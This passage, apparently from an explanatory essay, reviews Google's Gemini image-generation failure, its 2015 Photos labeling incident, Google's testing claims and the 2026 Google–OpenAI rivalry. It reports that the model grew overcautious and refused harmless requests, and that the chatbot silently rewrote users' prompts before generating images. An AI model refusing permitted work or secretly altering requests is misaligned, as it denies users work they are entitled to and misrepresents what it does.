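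Grant opened with concerns that AI would add to misinformation online, without saying whose concerns they were. This was not the most natural opening, since few people would mistake these pictures for historical photographs. He was better on the background. In 2015 Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google then stopped the app from labeling anything a gorilla, and the restriction was still in force nine years later. Google also spent years trying to make its products less offensive and more representative. Grant's account makes the Gemini failure look like an overcorrection, which is how Google described it the next day.

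In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave two causes for the failure. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that users who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, in Newton's newsletter, explained that the chatbot was rewriting users' requests to add diversity before it produced an image.

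The pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2, so they are not evidence of whether Ultra had beaten GPT-4 at law questions or algebra. They are relevant to Google's assurances about testing. In December Pichai and Hassabis had promised the "most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date", including tests for bias. Google added the image feature about two months later, and three weeks after that, users found a fault that a tester with a list of historical prompts should have caught.

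### Google and OpenAI in late 2026

Google is no longer clearly behind. OpenAI's Altman declared his own code red in December 2025 because of Gemini. In November 2026, Google released its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither leads the field. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first that month.

OpenAI still has more users. Alphabet said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A month before, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher because it would also include people who use its products less than once a week. However,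 OpenAI's figure covers all its products, while Google's excludes people who use Gemini only through Google Search.
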